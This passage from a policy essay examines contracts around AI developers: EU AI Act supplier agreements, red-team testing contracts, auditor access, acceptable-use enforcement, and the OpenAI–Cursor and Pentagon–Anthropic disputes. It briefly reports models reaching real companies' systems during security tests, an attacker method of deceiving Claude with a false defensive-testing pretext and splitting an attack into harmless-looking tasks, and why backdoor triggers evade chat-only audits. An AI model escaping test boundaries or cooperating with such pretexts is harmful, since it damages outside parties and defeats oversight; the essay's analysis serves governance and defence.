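The EU's AI Act requires some of these contracts. Under Article 25(4), a company that provides a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that decides who gets a loan, and the third parties that supply it with AI systems, tools, services, components or processes must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act.

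The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention model training, testing and evaluation among the work such third parties do. A labelling firm or an outside tester could therefore be covered. But the article covers a supplier to a frontier developer only if the supplier's work goes into a high-risk system, however powerful the developer's model is. The article also exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models, so it wouldn't have required an agreement with the maintainers of a library like LiteLLM.

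The article is much less specific than the EU's rules for banks' technology contracts. It doesn't list an audit right, a deadline for reporting a breach or a right to terminate. The parties have to work out what help is "necessary", and the stronger one will probably win most of the arguments. The EU's AI Office may recommend model terms, but companies would be free to ignore them. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 at the earliest.

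Okoro and Radeljić add that a clause copied from the AI Act does not by itself bring a foreign supplier under every duty in the Act. A data firm in Nairobi that signs a European lender's terms owes the duties in those terms to the lender. They also want EU clients to keep their demands proportionate, because a small supplier that gets a different questionnaire from each of its ten customers may spend its time answering them and neglect the data.

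### Tests that reach outsiders

Developers also hire companies to attack their models or to test what the models can attack. In 2026, models from several laboratories reached real companies during tests that involved Irregular, a contractor that examines the security of AI systems. An affected company may not know that a test was under way, and it generally can't enforce the testing contract because it isn't a party to it, a rule known as privity.

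A testing contract should say who limits which systems the model can reach, and who checks those limits before the model starts. If the developer assumes that the contractor has closed off the network, and the contractor assumes that the developer has approved the settings, neither may check. Both could sign a list of the systems the model may access. They could then run a harmless program in the test environment that tries to reach an outside address they control, and cancel the model's test if the program succeeds.

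Running more tests also raises the risk of an escape. If each run independently had a one in 1,000 chance of crossing the boundary, 2,000 runs would have about an 86 percent chance of producing at least one escape. Runs often share the same settings, so a single mistake could let many of them out at once. Someone therefore has to watch the test as it runs, with the power to stop it and no bonus for finishing on schedule.

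Notifying affected companies is likely to cause the most trouble, because telling an outside company that a model has entered its systems invites a lawsuit. The developer and the contractor may each prefer to wait for the other to do it. Their contract could require whoever notices the intrusion first to tell the other within an hour, and allow either to warn the affected company without the other's permission. A one-day deadline for that warning would be strict, but the affected company can't start looking for damage until it knows. If the contract names affected companies as third-party beneficiaries of the promise to warn them, they could also enforce it.

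### What an outside auditor needs

A tester who can only chat with a finished model may miss a backdoor. If the trigger is three words in a row from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and a million attempts would cover less than one in 100 million of them. An auditor looking for a backdoor needs the custody records, the results of the data filters and permission to question staff. The contract also has to identify the exact model under test and require the developer to report any later change, or the auditor may approve one version while the developer releases another.

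An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them, as the Gujarat trial suggested. It also depends on how the contract can end. A developer that can dismiss an auditor at any time without giving a reason can dismiss one for finding too many problems. A fixed term of two or three years would help, as would a ban on payment in the developer's shares.

An auditor without a right to publish can find a serious fault and be free to tell only the company responsible for it. Outsiders may then be unable to see the findings, as happened when RINA refused to show campaigners its reports on the burned factory in Karachi. Developers do have legitimate secrets, and describing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers. The contract could give the developer 30 days to request specific deletions, have an outsider decide any dispute, and let the auditor publish its overall conclusion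 regardless. Souly and colleagues' paper, written in part by staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that an unwelcome result can be published even when a developer cooperates in the research. But the paper describes a weakness that developers share, and a company might be less comfortable with a report on its own product.

Some developers have pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. This could solve much of the access problem, because an evaluator who is there every week can follow a training run as it happens. Satellite buyers do something similar when they station engineers in a manufacturer's plant. Embedded evaluators may become less independent, because people who share an office come to like one another. Rotating some of them each year would limit this while keeping enough people who understand the systems.

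A pledge to the public is also legally weak, since it may be unclear who could sue over it. The developer could strengthen it by signing a contract with the evaluators' organisation. That organisation might still hesitate to sue the developer, whose cooperation it needs, so the contract should let someone else, such as an insurer, enforce the access terms.

The White House accord with AI companies has a clause on outside auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses auditing in state legislation. The details of access, independence and publication matter as much here as in a private contract. A company that picks its own auditor, decides what the auditor sees and keeps the report to itself could truthfully say it had been audited. Unlike a pledge, legislation can bind developers that would never have volunteered. It can also require the auditor to send the full report to a regulator, so that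 a developer can keep its secrets from rivals without hiding its faults from the regulator.

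## Contracts with the customers of AI developers

Most customers accept an AI developer's standard terms, including an acceptable-use policy, without negotiating. The developer can then monitor its customers far more easily than they can monitor the developer. Only a few customers, such as the Pentagon or a popular software company, bring enough business to negotiate. In 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with Claude, and OpenAI threatened to stop supplying a coding tool because it distrusted the tool's new owner.

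### What developers forbid and how they enforce it

Developers generally forbid customers from using their models for hacking, fraud or building weapons. Many also forbid distillation, the training of one model on another model's answers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, so it can see much more than a compute provider, which mostly sees how heavily its chips are used. Automatic classifiers scan requests and answers for signs of forbidden use, and staff investigate suspicious accounts. The developer can then block an answer, restrict the account or close it.

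In October 2025 OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. That number doesn't measure how well the policies work, because nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. Like a factory's violation count, it can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved.

Anthropic described a harder case a month later. Hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. They told the model that they worked for a security firm doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic closed accounts over ten days as it identified them. Its policy already prohibited this use, but it was the purpose of the requests that breached the policy, and the hackers lied about their purpose.

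Losing an account is also a weak penalty for a criminal. Suppose a fraudster pays $20 for a subscription and expects to make $5,000 from a scam. In the inspection model, L is $20 plus the trouble of opening another account under a false name, so the fraudster goes ahead even if the developer is certain to notice afterwards. A company that has built its product on the developer's AI could lose months of work and many of its own customers if its account were suspended. The threat of suspension therefore works best on established businesses. The developer has to stop criminals by blocking the harmful answer before they receive it.

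### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. They argue that copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or most of its answers. The developer may then have nothing to license and must rely on contract law. Privity limits contract claims, because a stranger who collects a model's answers from a public website never agreed to the developer's terms. Even if the developer sues a customer, a court might find that federal copyright law overrides a contract that in effect forbids copying.

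Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worse in court than bans on harmful uses. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to forbid, partly because broad private terms can deter honest research.

Doubts about whether courts would enforce these contracts matter less while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer doesn't need a court order to close an account. They matter more for models that anyone can download, which the developer can't switch off. They also matter more for distillation, because a customer that has already copied a million answers keeps them after losing its account.

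### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. The admission concerned distillation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

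OpenAI's contract with Cursor had a change-of-control clause, which gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI did not have to show that Cursor had done anything wrong. Aerojet Rocketdyne requires its suppliers to report changes of ownership, probably for a similar reason, since a new owner may not keep the old one's promises.

OpenAI extended Cursor's access at the deadline instead of cutting it off, and announced a new agreement on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, received OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including its most capable model, Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok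 Build access to its models*).

### Telling a safety reason from a business reason

OpenAI had commercial reasons to cut Cursor off. It sells a rival coding tool, Codex, and the market research firm IDC (2026) argued that the decision strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative for people who wanted OpenAI's models. Musk and OpenAI's leaders had also spent the year fighting in court.

The ban on distillation serves both purposes, so it doesn't settle the question. A competitor that copies a model's abilities may leave out its safeguards, and it also avoids a great deal of research. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's own terms are similar.

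The details of the notice are mixed evidence about whether OpenAI acted out of concern for safety. OpenAI refused to supply future models, including Astra, but let Cursor keep the existing ones for another 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed. A company worried about safety would plausibly be strictest about its most dangerous model, and OpenAI had recently slowed Astra's development over cybersecurity concerns. But International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models by paying OpenAI directly or by going through Microsoft or Amazon. Cutting off one route would therefore have achieved little if OpenAI feared what those users would do with its models. It might also have achieved little if OpenAI feared that SpaceX would collect the models' answers, because Cursor's software would presumably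 still have handled answers that came through the other routes.

The reversal is just as ambiguous. SpaceX had the same owner and history in December as in August, so either the new protections satisfied OpenAI or its commercial interests had changed. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public. Nobody has confirmed these guesses, and outsiders know almost nothing about the protections.

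To make the reason for a safety suspension easier to check, a contract could require the developer to state beforehand which term the customer had broken or was likely to break, and what would end the suspension. An independent reviewer could examine the evidence and publish a short finding that leaves out trade secrets. A developer with a commercial motive would find it awkward to name a safeguard, because its rival could adopt it and end the suspension. A change-of-control clause has none of these requirements, so it is equally useful to a developer whether or not it has a real safety concern.

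The episode also shows how competition weakens a developer's threat. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of user traffic, and a co-founder of Anthropic said his company would keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, so it had its own reason to maintain good relations. A customer that can switch to another model has little reason to accept one developer's terms unless the other developers insist on them too.

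### What customers can ask of developers

An AI developer's customers also need protection from its mistakes. If a contract caps the developer's liability, the customer can bear most of a loss, just as the developer can when a data supplier's liability is capped. Damages alone may then give the developer little reason to test an update more carefully.

Mack, who runs the contract-analysis company TermScout, says that in 2025, as insurance covered less and indemnities shrank, customers increasingly wanted evidence of how a supplier ran its AI systems. Contracts named who was responsible for oversight, set thresholds for reporting incidents, and let the customer audit when the system behaved in certain ways, without waiting for a breach. Mack gives no sample or counts, and she advises companies on such contracts, so her account is better evidence of what well-advised customers ask for than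 of what most customers get.

She also argues that audit rights changed suppliers' behaviour even when customers did not use them often. This could be true if suppliers expected an audit whenever something went wrong. But NASA never used its right to Boeing's simulator data, and banks left thousands of critical contracts unaudited for three years. A developer that has had many customers but few audits would probably not worry much about being audited.

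A customer can detect some faults without an audit. It can keep 1,000 test questions with known answers and run them every week. Suppose the model normally gets 20 wrong and suddenly gets 40 wrong. If its true error rate were still 2 percent and the errors were independent, a result that bad would occur less than once in 10,000 weeks. The customer can then demand an explanation, or go back to an older version if the contract keeps one available. Like an aluminium buyer that stretches its own samples, the customer gets results that the supplier doesn't control.

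These tests can't show whether the developer protects the model from theft, trains on the customer's data, or skipped its own safety tests. Someone has to examine records and systems inside the company to find out. A developer with thousands of business customers would have good reason to refuse separate visits from each. A pooled audit is more realistic, but the customers would have to organise it. European banks are better placed than most customers because the law already requires them to obtain audit rights.

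### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

As a customer, the Pentagon can write its own terms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran on classified networks inside Maven, a system sold by the contractor Palantir. Anthropic maintains that its Pentagon contracts never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

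In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put a right to "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told it to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. On 27 February Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours later. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two laws, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

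The designation ended Anthropic's own contract and also let the Pentagon bar contractors and subcontractors from using Claude in its projects. The Pentagon asked some of them to certify that they weren't using it. In effect, the Pentagon added a flow-down clause to contracts that other companies had already signed. Its direct agreement with Anthropic was small for the company, worth less in total than a fifth of the $1.25 billion that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX each month for computing. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, its losses from the exclusion are in the billions.

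The Pentagon's case is about reliability. It told the court that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on television in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who supplies the department besides weapons developers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he listed are much broader than the two limits that Anthropic describes.

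Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law for hostile foreign suppliers and that the Pentagon has stretched it to cover any contractor. It also says the Pentagon skipped a required procedure and punished the company for its public statements about AI safety. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

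The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for a buyer. An army can't rely on a tool whose maker may disagree with its orders, just as an aircraft manufacturer wouldn't accept an engine on those terms. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did within a day, but a weaker one to stop other companies from using Claude. The Pentagon nevertheless persuaded an appeals court that no milder measure would have worked.

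### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, one in California and the other in Washington.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who can create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
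| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA doesn't require a bad motive, while the dissenting judge thought it does. The court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked one.

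The majority's reasoning on control matters for any developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also counted past refusals that Anthropic had later fixed. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed FASCSA's mandatory steps before the designation but called the error harmless.

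On this reading, a safety limit that a supplier writes into its terms or trains into its product can count as a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon must now weigh each limit against the risk of losing every customer that does defence work.

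On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The FASCSA designation remains in force, but contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

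### Tillipman's case against governing by procurement

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, thinks the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons increasingly come from deals between the government and individual vendors, and that the argument over whether the Pentagon or the companies should control military AI misses this deeper problem. The deals bind only the parties that signed them, and the public didn't debate them and can't read most of them.

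Her main example is OpenAI's agreement, which allows any lawful use and sets limits by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After employees and users protested, OpenAI added a promise that nobody would "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the model to summarise messages on a foreign network, and the summary describes 200 Americans who wrote to people there. The Pentagon could say that any surveillance of them was incidental. Unless the contract defines surveillance, the Pentagon would be the first to decide whether the promise was broken, since it interprets the laws the contract refers to.

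OpenAI would also have trouble enforcing its reading. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", more flexible agreements outside the main procurement rules, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated. By the time it terminates, the forbidden use has already happened. It also may not be able to terminate. The Washington Post reported that officials would use government powers to keep Anthropic's Claude until they had a replacement.

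Tillipman accepts that technical controls may do better. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon only in its own cloud, where it can update its classifiers and staff with security clearances can monitor use. Those controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens. But OpenAI also promises in the contract to allow any lawful use, and it is unclear whether that promise or the classifier would prevail if a lawful request were blocked. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that he expected at least one competitor to do whatever the government wanted.

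She concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. One reply is that Congress may not act for years, and a weak contract limit is better than none until it does. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed within days of the protests, much faster than any statute could. But the parties can remove a clause just as quickly, perhaps without announcing it. Contracts seem more useful here for adding technical controls and records to a legal limit than for setting the limit.

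### The civilian government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogues that federal agencies buy from, tried to put similar terms into civilian contracts. Its first draft, dated 6 March 2026, gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose and overrode the vendor's own terms. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) reports that, under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Vendors would have had 60 days to accept or lose their place in the catalogue.

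The draft also contained terms that a safety-minded customer might want. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), contractors would have had to report incidents within 72 hours, and the government could have run automated tests and suspended a system that failed. But the tests were for compliance with "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on partisan or ideological judgments, so the right to suspend had little to do with accidents.

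Companies objected, and the GSA relaxed its clause in stages. A revised draft in June dropped a ban on foreign AI components. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints in August, including about the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause of 28 September covers only purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It replaces the principles on bias with a call for reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026). It took effect on 19 October as a "deviation", which lets officials use it before the GSA completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

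The clause requires contractors to give notice of incidents and model changes, and to pass some duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. This will be hard for small firms. For example, a company with 200 employees that sells a document tool built on someone else's model must notify the government when the model changes. But it learns of changes only if the developer tells it, and it accepted the developer's terms with a click. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) confirms that contractors stay responsible even when they don't control the model.

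Contractors may check their subcontractors through written statements, certificates and existing audit reports. These cost little but can be unreliable, since SPI's customers also held certificates for its aluminium. The GSA could get better evidence by requesting notices directly from the few developers behind most of these products, so that each small contractor wouldn't have to ask separately.

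### When each side can make the other comply

A developer has the most power over a customer when it runs the model itself, can recognise a breach from the customer's requests, and supplies something the customer can't get elsewhere. OpenAI ran the models that Cursor used, but Cursor had alternatives. The Pentagon had alternatives too, and it used Claude partly through Palantir's system, where Anthropic's rights depended on its contract with Palantir.

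These two disputes only partly fit the prediction that sellers suspend small customers more readily than large ones. Developers routinely close the accounts of unknown users, and OpenAI reached a settlement with SpaceX. But Anthropic held to its limits against one of the most powerful customers in the world and accepted the loss of business. It may have expected to win in court, or thought that giving way would hurt it more by alienating employees and other customers. A firm's convictions can matter more than the simple model predicts.

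Customers can discipline a developer when they can detect its faults and take their business elsewhere, preferably together. Large customers can do this alone, and the law can help small ones by requiring the same terms of everyone. But a powerful customer's demands depend on what it stands to lose. An insurer that pays for a model's mistakes wants more testing. The Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, and it used the strongest sanction available to any buyer to punish a supplier for keeping a safety limit. The people whom a surveillance system might watch were not party to that contract, so their protection depended on whether the supplier would give up the sale.
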